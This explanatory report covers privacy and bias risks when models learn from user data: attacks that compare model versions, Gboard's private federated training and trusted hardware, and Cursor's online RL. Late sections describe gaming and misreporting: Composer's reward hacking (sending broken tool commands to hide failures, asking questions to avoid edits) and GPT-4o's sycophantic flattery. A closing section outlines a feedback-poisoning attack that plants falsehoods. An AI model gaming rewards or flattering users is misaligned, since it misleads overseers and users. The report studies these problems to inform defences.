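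The attacker also needs detailed outputs from the model. For a classifier, this is the probability of the correct label. For the Llama models, Fu and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, which falls when the text is in the training data. A video app that shows only a ranked list of recommendations reveals neither, even if its model changes every minute.

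Withholding the probabilities is still not a complete defence. Fu and colleagues found that it lowered the attack's F1 score by only about 3 points. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under realistic assumptions, an attacker who sees only whether each answer is right or wrong gains no accuracy from the old version, but their proof covers a single update. Over 80 updates of an overfitted model, the pattern of right and wrong answers shows roughly when the record was in the training data.

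They tested two other defences, dropout and differential privacy. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units, here during both training and use. For differential privacy, the table gives the total budget ε for all the updates. The text model sorts film reviews into five classes, and the image model sorts photographs into ten.

| Defence | Attack F1, text | Model accuracy, text | Attack F1, images | Model accuracy, images |
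|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 43% | 78% | 72% |
| Label only | 88% | 43% | 76% | 72% |
| Dropout, 30% of units | 75% | 40% | 74% | 71% |
| Dropout, 50% of units | 58% | 41% | 61% | 72% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 30 | 36% | 40% | 40% | 52% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 17% | 38% | 26% | 41% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that dropout offers the best balance. Their image results support this, because differential privacy lowered accuracy there by at least 20 points. On text, however, differential privacy with ε = 30 did better than the lighter dropout, lowering accuracy by the same 3 points and reducing the attack far more. The formal guarantee at ε = 30 is almost empty, since it allows one record to make an outcome ten trillion times as likely, so the evidence for protection here comes from the test rather than the guarantee.

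Differential privacy reduced accuracy more for language models that generate text in the earlier tests by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues. With ε = 5, accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23% to 12%, and the model mostly suggested very common words. Even with ε = 111, accuracy was only 13%. Companies that train phone keyboards with differential privacy have since found ways to reduce this loss.

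### Deletion requests

European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased. A company can honour it by retraining without the data, but if the old version is still accessible, there are then two models whose training data differ mainly in the records someone wanted removed.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, retrained models after deleting a single record and gave the attacker both versions. On a decision tree that performed about equally well on its training data and on new data, the usual attack on the original model had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. The attack that compared the two versions reached 0.89, so the deletion exposed a record that had been well hidden. The attack also worked when they deleted a group of records together, and when they added new records at the same time.

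For language models, the attacker may recover the deleted text itself. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned a model on a set of documents, then fine-tuned a fresh copy without a tenth of them. For each possible next word, their attack starts from the new version's probability p′ and moves past the old version's probability p, in the direction of the deleted data:

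log q = log p′ + w·(log p − log p′)

With w = 2, q is proportional to p²/p′. Suppose the old version gives one word a probability of 20% and the new version gives it 5%, while both give another word 30%. Then p²/p′ is 0.8 for the first word and 0.3 for the second, so the attack picks the first, although both versions give the second a higher probability.

Wu and colleagues gave the attacker the first half of each deleted passage and counted how often the attack reproduced the rest exactly. On one benchmark, with the small model Phi-1.5, the attack reproduced 0.4% of the passages using only the new version, 10.1% using only the old version and 22.4% using both. With the larger Llama2-7B, the figures were 1.3%, 38.4% and 43.8%. For the larger model, most of the leak came from the old version, which would have leaked the text even without the deletion. Retraining protected people well from anyone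 who had only the new version, so withdrawing the old one matters more than the choice of deletion method. Wu and colleagues also recovered details from simulated patient records, using a patient's known details as the starting text.

Deleting one person's data can also expose other people. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who requests the deletion of their own data, then queries both versions of the model about other people's records. The deletion barely changes the model's answers on records that remain in the training set, because the model still fits them closely, but it has more effect on answers about records the model never trained on. A record whose answers stay steady is therefore probably still in the training set. The attacker has to know a lot, including the training method, the network design and what the data looks like. *Revisiting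 Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also found a higher risk for the remaining records, using five deletion methods on six datasets.

Chen and colleagues found that publishing only the predicted label, flattening the probabilities and differential privacy were effective defences against their attack, but publishing only the highest probability was not. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes a 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues that works even when only the predicted label is published. It adds small disturbances to the target record and compares how the two versions respond.

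### The exposure from a frozen model

A frozen model gives an attacker one version to query, however long it stays in service. Hayes and colleagues found that strong attacks on single language models stayed below an AUC of 0.7 in practical settings, but that some conditions made the models leak more. Training twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74 in a model with 44 million parameters. Examples that came later in training also tended to be more exposed. Updates often combine these conditions, because developers may run several passes over a small batch, and the new data always comes last. A model that learns from its users can therefore expose recent data more than a frozen model does, even to an attacker who sees only the latest version.

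A frozen model has no successive versions to compare, so attackers cannot use it to tell when a record was added or deleted. But the developer also cannot delete a record from it. The record stays in the parameters, where a single-version attack may find it, until the developer withdraws the model. Someone who wants their record deleted must therefore choose between a lasting exposure that is usually weak and a removal that can expose the record more to anyone who kept the old version.

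Freezing a model doesn't prevent these attacks if an earlier version is public. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues describe a company that fine-tunes a freely available language model on its own emails and never updates it again. An employee can download the original and compare it with the fine-tuned one, which exposes the emails just as an update would. The company can reduce the leak by returning only the few most likely next words from the fine-tuned model. In the researchers' tests, shortening this list made the phrases the attack recovered less specific to the private data, and the words users still saw were as good as before.

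## Phone keyboards that learn from what people type

When a company updates a phone keyboard's model, it puts the new version on millions of phones, where anyone can copy it and compare it with the previous one. The training data is also unusually sensitive, because people type passwords, diagnoses and private messages. Google has trained models for its keyboard, Gboard, on users' typing since 2017, and now does so under a mathematical limit on what each model can reveal about one user.

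### New words

A keyboard's language model suggests the next word and helps correct mistyped ones. It picks from a fixed list, which in Gboard holds roughly 10,000 to 30,000 words. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) gives "COVID-19" and "Wordle" as examples of words that the US English list lacked when people began typing them. Retraining alone can't fix this, since the model can't suggest a word that isn't on its list.

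Some words missing from a keyboard's word list can come from sources other than users' typing. Google worked with the Spanish language academy to add common names, technical terms and verb forms used in Spain. The share of typed words missing from the list fell by 7.3%, and people typed faster.

Google finds new words in users' typing by building them up one character at a time. If "CO" is already known to be a common beginning, a phone whose owner typed "COVID-19" reports only "COV", and the phone randomly alters some of its reports. The server keeps the beginnings that enough phones report and sends them to a new group of about 500,000 users. The words found this way account for 16.8% of the words people type in English that are missing from the keyboard's vocabulary. The privacy guarantee is ε = 0.315 per word, but each user can contribute 60 words in 60 days, for a total of 18.9 under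 the basic composition rule.

### Training on the phones

In federated learning, the phones do the training. McMahan and Ramage (2017), in *Federated Learning*, announced Google's first test of it in Gboard, which worked in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to a group of phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy on what its owner has recently typed.
3. The phone sends back only the difference between the new parameters and the old ones.
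4. The server averages the differences, adds the average to the model and begins the next round.

Phones help train the model only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so training doesn't slow typing or drain the battery. The finished model also runs on the phone, so suggestions don't have to wait for a server.

A parameter difference reveals less than the text it was computed from, but a dishonest server operator could still learn a lot from it. Secure aggregation hides the individual differences. In simplified form, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its difference and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel in the total, so the operator sees the sum but not any single phone's difference.

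### Limiting one phone's influence

The average can also reveal someone's typing, for example if only one person in the group typed a certain phrase. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google limits this. Each phone shrinks its difference if it is longer than a maximum length C. The server adds up the differences from 6,500 phones and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 7C, which is about a thousandth of C in the average. Rounds with 500 phones and noise of 0.54C gave about the same accuracy, because the noise in the average was the same, but they protected each phone far less.

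Training takes thousands of rounds, so the noise can build up. The usual remedy is to pick users at random in each round, which hides who took part and allows less noise. Google can't do this because it can reach only the phones that happen to be charging. It instead uses DP-FTRL, which adds noise to the running total of the differences.

If each of 3,000 rounds added fresh noise, the noise in the total would be √3,000, or about 55, times that of one round. DP-FTRL builds the total from blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, each with its own noise, so the total after any round needs at most 12 blocks. Each phone's update also appears in up to 12 blocks, so every block needs √12 times as much noise to protect the update equally well. The noise in the total is then at most √12 × √12 = 12 times that of one round, if each phone contributes only once.

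Google states the resulting limit in a form called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), from Bun and Steinke's *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016). A training procedure M satisfies it with budget ρ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and every α above 1,

D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρα

Here D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the budget is simple to work out. If one person can change a result by at most Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, then ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), so doubling the noise cuts ρ to a quarter. When a company trains repeatedly on the same people, the ρ values add up. To convert ρ to the more familiar ε, use

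ε ≤ ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google released its first model with a formal privacy guarantee, a Spanish model with ρ = 0.81, in February 2022. More than twenty such models followed. A timer on each phone spaces out its contributions, but when the population is small, the same phones have to contribute more often. The table shows four next-word models, with ε calculated at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

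| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds trained | Most contributions per phone | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 14.9 |
| French, France | 2.79 million | 1,280 | 5 | 0.89 | 9.9 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| English, US, with secure aggregation | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | 5.0 |

People in Portugal got a much weaker privacy guarantee than people in Brazil, even though Portugal's model trained for about a seventh as many rounds. The formula slightly overstates ε. For another model with ρ = 0.89, Xu and colleagues used a tighter method and calculated an ε of 9.01. However, the guarantee applies to each device, not each person, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet has less protection. It also leaves out the privacy lost in a modest number of trial runs.

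The noise reduced accuracy only slightly, partly because Google first trained the models on public web text. In US English, the private model did about as well as the non-private one it replaced. In five European languages, users picked 3% to 8% more of the suggestions than before, but the private networks there replaced simple word-sequence models, so the gain came from a better kind of model as well as from users' data.

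### The phones that take part

A training round can use only the phones available at the time, and they are not typical of all phones. Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018) saw this in *Applied Federated Learning*, when they trained a small model to decide when Gboard should show a search suggestion. Training went fastest around midnight in North America, when most phones were charging. Phones that charge during the day are more likely to be old, with worn batteries. Many of the phones available during the North American day were in or around India, where devices often come set to US English. The model's error rose by day and fell at night as the mix of phones changed.

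Suppose a million phones are available every night and another million are each available one night in five. If the server picks at random from the phones available each night, the first group supplies 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83%, of the contributions. The model then mostly reflects the typing of people who have reliable Wi-Fi and charge their phones every night. Neither adding noise nor averaging over more rounds corrects this.

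When Google trained a Japanese model over 38 days, it found that about 35.5 million phones were available at some point but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task from the server, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one, for example because someone unplugged the phone. The 3,000 rounds of training needed 19.5 million contributions, an average of 2.3 per contributing phone.

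### Moving the training to protected servers

Under the old system, users also had to trust Google to add the noise. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, listed verifying the server's privacy guarantees as a remaining challenge. In September 2026, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, described a replacement that Google now uses for Gboard. It relies on trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that are designed to keep even the server's owner from reading the data inside. The chip can also issue a signed report of exactly which software is running there. The new system works as follows:

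1. Google publishes the training program and a policy that lists which programs may read the data, in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
2. The phone checks that the policy is in the log, encrypts its typing data and uploads it once.
3. A key service, which itself runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to a protected server running a program on the list.
4. The program trains the model inside the protected servers, limiting each phone's influence and adding noise as before, and releases only the noisy results.
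5. The key service is designed to stop releasing the key after a set time, such as 30 days.

Outside experts can read the program and check that it adds the noise. Google may keep some of the processing of each user's data secret, but experts can still check that the program limits the effect of that processing.

After a crash, the system must not repeat a round whose result is already public. Doing so would release that result again with different noise, and anyone could average the two versions to remove some of the noise. If the program fails in round 206, for example, it can resume from any of rounds 200 to 205 but not from an earlier one.

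### Fewer contributions and less noise

More phones can contribute with the one-time upload because preparing it takes much less work than training. For the Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Under the old system, 8.5 million phones contributed in 38 days. Most of the available phones that did not upload had no suitable data.

The new method also counts each upload about equally. In the example with two groups of a million phones, a phone from the second group has a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) of uploading within six nights, so the first group's share falls from 83% to 58%. Waiting longer would reduce it further but leave less time for training before the keys expire. If the keys last 30 days, six days of collecting leaves 24 for training.

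Because the server holds all the uploads before training, it can space out each phone's contributions as widely as possible. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the old system allowed up to eight contributions per phone, sometimes only 561 rounds apart. With 11.8 million uploads, the new system needed at most three, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The new system reached ρ = 0.232 with noise of 5.16C, while the old one would have needed 9.54C.

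Google then tested an English model from the new system on Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. Typing speed and the share of words users corrected were about the same as with the existing model.

| | Existing model | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Privacy budget ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 | 4.7 |

Daly and colleagues recalculated the old model's budget using the newer noise method, so the comparison is fair on that point. The reduction looks smaller beside the 2023 US English model, which had already reached 0.25, although that model only predicted the next word. Google tried only one configuration per model, so better settings may exist.

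Both arms used recently trained models, so the test doesn't measure what users would lose if Google stopped updating the keyboard. Faster training doesn't guarantee fresher data, because the new system doesn't use anything uploaded after training starts, while the old one could learn from new typing until its last round.

### Reading the privacy budget

At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ln(1/δ) is about 23.03, so the two budgets convert as

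0.215 + 2√(0.215 × 23.03) ≈ 4.7

0.641 + 2√(0.641 × 23.03) ≈ 8.3

Apart from the allowance δ, one person's data can make an outcome up to about 106 times as likely under the new budget and 4,100 times under the old one. An attacker who starts at even odds on whether someone's data was used could become 99% sure under the new budget, and 99.98% sure under the old one, after seeing the most revealing outcomes. On these figures alone, both guarantees seem weak.

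But outcomes that revealing are very rare. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) argues that a single pair of ε and δ gives an incomplete picture, and recommends a description based on Gaussian noise, which also gives an attacker's success rate. Gboard's noise is Gaussian, so this can be calculated from ρ. With one person's data in or out at even odds, the best possible attacker guesses correctly at most

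Φ(√(2ρ)/2)

of the time, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 63% for ρ = 0.215 and 71% for ρ = 0.641, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the attacker accepts wrongly flagging 10% of the people whose data Google didn't use, the attack can identify at most 27% of those whose data it did use under the new budget, and 44% under the old one. Those limits are useful, and they hold even against an attacker who knows everyone else's data.

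These privacy figures apply to one training run. If Google trained one English model after another for a year on the same people's typing, the new system could complete about 17 runs and the old one six. The total privacy loss would be 3.7 (17 × 0.215) for the new system and 3.8 (6 × 0.641) for the old. An attacker who kept every version could then be right up to 91% of the time with the new system and 92% with the old. Google can use the improvement for stronger privacy or more frequent updates, but three times as many updates would use up nearly all of the privacy gain.

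### Trusting the hardware

In 2017, McMahan and Ramage wrote that all the training data stayed on the phone. In the new system, the phone encrypts the data and sends it to a server that decrypts it, so its secrecy depends on the server's chip. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the chip protections Google uses, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, have known weaknesses.

Some attacks infer private data from side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a program takes or which parts of memory it uses. *SNPeek*, a toolkit for measuring such leaks on AMD's hardware, found previously unnoticed ones in programs built to protect privacy. Other attacks steal the keys that prove what a chip is running. An attacker with these keys could make unprotected software look protected. SecurityWeek reports on one such attack, TEE.fail, which works on both AMD and Intel systems and uses a device placed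 between the processor and its memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracts a root key seed from an older AMD server chip, EPYC Milan, using software alone.

The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most outside hackers. But Google owns the servers, and the system is supposed to protect users even from Google. The system therefore protects well against a careless engineer or a hidden change of policy, but less well against a company or government willing to tamper with its own machines. The access policy sets a minimum firmware version for AMD chips, which keeps out chips with known flaws once a fix exists.

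Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to find new side channels and recommend several layers of protection. Their design for Google collects statistics from Android's safety features. It combines protected hardware with a new form of secure aggregation, so no server ever holds one person's raw data, even inside the protected area. The design adds up numbers but can't yet train a keyboard model. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, which describes an earlier use of protected servers to find new words, similarly states that the guarantees depend on the chips working correctly.

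The old system sent data that revealed less, but users had to rely more on Google's assurances about how its servers handled that data. The exception was models that used secure aggregation, which slowed training. The new system sends the text itself but lets outsiders check the program. It is the better choice for users who trust chips more than company policies.

Moving training to servers also removes the limit that a phone's hardware puts on model size. So far Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way, using as few as 14 machines. Much larger models would probably need protected graphics processors and faster links between servers. The TEE.fail attack can also defeat the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors.

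### SwiftKey and data from before 2018

Microsoft trained SwiftKey, its phone keyboard, on central servers with text that users had typed. Because of privacy rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, the company limited the training data to text from 2018 or earlier. It could still retrain its models, but only on text older than the word "COVID-19". *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the old models handled recent language poorly, and that differential privacy let Microsoft train on newer typing.

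Researchers trained a small model on public text, then on users' typing with a differential privacy target of ε = 14 at δ = 10⁻⁸. The formal guarantee is weak, since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, but the noise added for privacy reduced accuracy less when there were more users. On one test of next-word prediction, privacy lowered accuracy from 17.05% to 16.31% with 1.9 million users, and only from 17.27% to 17.17% with 6.8 million. The larger run also used more user text and more public training data, so some of the improvement may not be due to the number of users.

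SwiftKey's method has a selection bias too. Some users had typed about 67,000 sentences and others only 20. Microsoft gave every sentence the same chance of selection but allowed at most one sentence per user in each batch of about 65,000. With 280 million sentences in total, the heaviest typists would appear in almost every batch and the lightest in about one in 200. The light typists have less influence on the model, but their typing is also easier to keep private.

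In a live test against the existing model, the new one cut the share of typing that needed correcting from 7.34% to 7.21% for the newest users, but made almost no difference for everyone else. Abouelenin and colleagues attribute this to SwiftKey's personal model, which learns each user's habits and after a while outweighs any improvement in the shared model. The test doesn't show how much the newer data helped, because the two shared models also differed in design and vocabulary, and the older one had been trained with differential privacy.

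Differential privacy limits what the finished model can reveal, but it doesn't protect the typing that Microsoft stores for training. Microsoft replaces names and other identifying details with a placeholder, whereas Google encrypts Gboard's uploads and aims to keep the stored text unreadable even to itself.

### A music app with a frozen network

A developer can also avoid the problem by never training on users' data. Xu (2026), in *MeloTune*, describes an iPhone app that predicts a listener's mood a few minutes ahead and chooses songs to match. The network has 94,552 parameters, and its weights stay frozen after release, which Xu calls "a deliberate privacy choice". Xu trained it on 204 sessions of his own listening, so an attacker who copies it can learn nothing about the app's customers, but it also reflects only one person's habits.

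The app still adapts to each listener through a small set of numbers on the phone, which adjust its estimate of how energising a song feels. There is one for each combination of genre and time of day, and the app updates it after events such as a skip or a change of volume:

new adjustment = 0.15 × latest signal + 0.85 × old adjustment

The adjustment takes full effect after 20 observations, and each update takes two multiplications and no backward pass. After one afternoon and evening with a single listener, the app had lowered its estimate for pop by 0.179 on a scale from −1 to 1. The rule responds to skips, but no controlled test has shown that it improves the choice of songs.

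These adjustments also weaken the privacy argument for freezing the network, because they learn from the listener and stay on the phone. The network could in principle do the same, with more computing and a risk of forgetting what it learned earlier. Freezing guarantees that the developer never needs to collect customers' listening history to keep the app running. Improving the network for other people requires their data, and Xu will ask volunteers in a planned study of about ten listeners to let the app log their sessions.

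## Coding and chat assistants trained on their users' reactions

A phone keyboard learns from what people type, and a coding or chat assistant can also learn from how people react to its output, such as whether a programmer keeps a suggested line of code or a chat user clicks the thumbs-up button. Developers can collect huge numbers of these reactions at almost no cost, like the skips and likes that train video recommenders. But the reactions record whether people approved of an answer, and people sometimes approve of bad answers.

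### When to show a suggestion

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought it in August 2026 and had renamed it Grok Build by the end of November, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The name now also covers SpaceX's own command-line coding tool, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Cursor published the research on its models before the purchase.

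Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change after every keystroke or cursor movement. If the programmer presses the Tab key, the editor makes the change. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, and they explain how Cursor trains it on programmers' responses.

A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer, so it is often better to show nothing. In 2022, the rival assistant GitHub Copilot handled this with a separate small model that scored each situation from 11 inputs, and it skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor changed the Tab model itself through reinforcement learning, which gives each action a number called a reward and makes high-reward actions more frequent. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25,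 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user has a chance p of accepting a suggestion, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%. Below that, showing nothing gives a higher reward, so training pushes the model to make only suggestions that meet this threshold. The model doesn't have to output an estimate of p. For a different threshold t, the developer can set the rewards to 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

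The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but programmers were interrupted less often. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 30, so the number of rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49.

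### Why the data must come from the current version

The training rule comes from a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J = E[R · ∇log π(a | s)]

Here J is the model's average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward for that action, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to that action. The theorem shows how to change the parameters to raise J, but the average E is over actions that the current model takes, so after an update the old data comes from a different model.

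Suppose that in a given situation users accept suggestion X 40% of the time and suggestion Y 30% of the time, giving average rewards of 0.15 for X and 0.05 for Y. If the current model shows each half the time, then over 100 occasions the rewards total 7.5 for X and 2.5 for Y, so the update favours X. If the data instead comes from an older version that showed Y 90% of the time, the totals are 1.5 for X and 4.5 for Y, so the update favours the worse suggestion because the older version showed it more often.

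The police patrol urn double-counted findings in a similar way, and the same correction would work here. The developer could weight each old example by how much more or less often the current model would have taken that action than the old version did. But the weights become large, and the estimates noisy, for suggestions that the old version rarely made. Cursor instead sends each new version to its users and collects fresh data from them, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step, or 25 to 33 million requests at the average rate of traffic. Most other developers, according to Jackson and colleagues, release a new model every few months.

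Fresh data doesn't remove every blind spot, because users can only accept or reject suggestions that the model shows. If training has almost stopped the model from making suggestions in a rare programming language, the model gets very little data that could reverse this, just as a crime forecast gets few findings from streets that officers no longer visit.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs, such as editing several files and running commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar cycle for it. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, where software can imitate a computer well but a human user badly. Training on real sessions avoids having to imitate the user. Each cycle takes about five hours:

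1. Collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and convert their reactions into rewards.
2. Calculate how to adjust all the model's weights, and apply the changes.
3. Run the new version through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark.
4. If the tests show no significant loss, release it to users.

Training runs on separate machines from those that answer requests, so users don't wait for it. In live tests of Composer 1.5, edits still in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are useful gains for a few hours' work, but the first two measures are close to the reactions that the training rewards. They are evidence that the training improves what it rewards, but not that the code has fewer faults that appear a month later.

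Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores, a problem known as reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The Tab model's zero reward for silence is deliberate, and the 25% threshold limits how often silence is the better choice. Composer's reward had no similar limit on asking questions, and its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

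Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in training on real users than in a simulation, because people with work to finish complain. Each hack then serves as a bug report. The argument is persuasive for broken commands and missing edits, which annoy users and are easy to count. It is less persuasive when users enjoy the fault, as happened with ChatGPT.

Feedback also becomes scarcer as tasks get longer. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before anyone looks at the result. A single verdict on hundreds of steps gives little information about which step was wrong. For a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor added short written hints at the point of a mistake, such as a list of the available tools. The hint changes the probabilities the model assigns to words, and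 training moves the model towards those probabilities for that step alone.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, every few months. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists effects beyond flattery, including validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some for deeply personal advice.

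OpenAI trains its chat models with a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

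A modest increase in the weight given to user approval can be enough to make a model flatter its users. OpenAI didn't publish its figures, but suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If approval has 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Once approval has more than a third of the weight, training pushes the model towards flattery in every situation of this kind.

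OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for several reasons:

- The offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of those that could hold up a release measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might cause, so they were not designed to catch a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users.
- The live test gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage.
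- Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy.

The live test was the weakest safeguard because it partly measured the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to get more thumbs-up clicks will probably get more of them in a test, whether or not its answers improved. OpenAI followed the test results despite its experts' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

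The company noticed the problem over the weekend after the release. Late on Sunday it reduced the damage without changing the model's parameters by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A developer that keeps its old versions can undo a bad update quickly, but it cannot recall the answers people received in the meantime.

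OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from OpenAI, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

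The last promise is hard to combine with fast updating. To find out whether people are still glad of some advice after three months, a developer has to wait three months. A model updated every five hours can use only reactions that arrive within about five hours, so faster updating makes it depend more on first impressions. LiveUpdate, the recommender that trains on ten minutes of data, misses later purchases for the same reason.

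### What a thumbs-up measures

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar trouble with a chat model in public use. Its developers trained separate models to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, both predictions agreed well with the developers' usual measure of quality. But an attempt to train the chat model directly on such predictions failed, and the developers found several biases that explain why:

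- Users often skip rating a clarifying question and rate the final answer instead, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the predictor favours flattery.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative clicks from others, such as requests for images. The predictor can score well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the answer.
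- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

Composer's reward had the opposite fault from the first of these, because it led the model to ask too many questions. A missing click or edit does not show whether a question was worth asking, and each developer handled this missing information in a way that pushed its model in a different direction.

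The chat model's developers now use the predictions only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers. This limits the damage because ranking can choose only among answers the model already produces, while direct training keeps changing the model toward higher-scoring answers.

Dropping users' clicks wouldn't remove the bias, because the main reward often comes from a preference model, a network trained to score answers as people would. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such models with pairs of answers that differed in a single feature, such as extra flattery, length or vagueness. The models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models rewarded features that people slightly disliked. A developer that trains an assistant to score well on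 such a model can end up with one that flatters more than any group of users asked for.

### Users who steer a model on purpose

Ordinary users bias a model without intending to, but some may do it deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) challenged two reasons developers have had for thinking this risk is small. The first is that millions of honest votes should drown out a few dishonest ones, and the second is that training on users' reactions is supposed to affect a model's style more than its knowledge.

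The attacker can only write prompts and vote on answers. They phrase requests so that the model sometimes gives the true answer and sometimes a false one, then vote for the false one. When the developer later trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer to other people, including those who ask in an ordinary way. The attack worked for invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits. It also worked with two training methods, so changing the training method is not a defence by itself.

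The experiments used two open models with seven billion parameters each and simulated logs of user feedback. In one set, the attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 training examples. To find an upper limit, Hillel and colleagues also placed false answers directly in the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer relying on such a test would not notice the problem.

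One attacker would have a far smaller share of the votes on a large service. If honest users cast a million votes, 200 dishonest ones are 0.02% of the total. Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, which would make a large service less safe than this percentage suggests. They show in their own tests that the attack is possible, but not how many votes it would take against a commercial assistant that filters its feedback.

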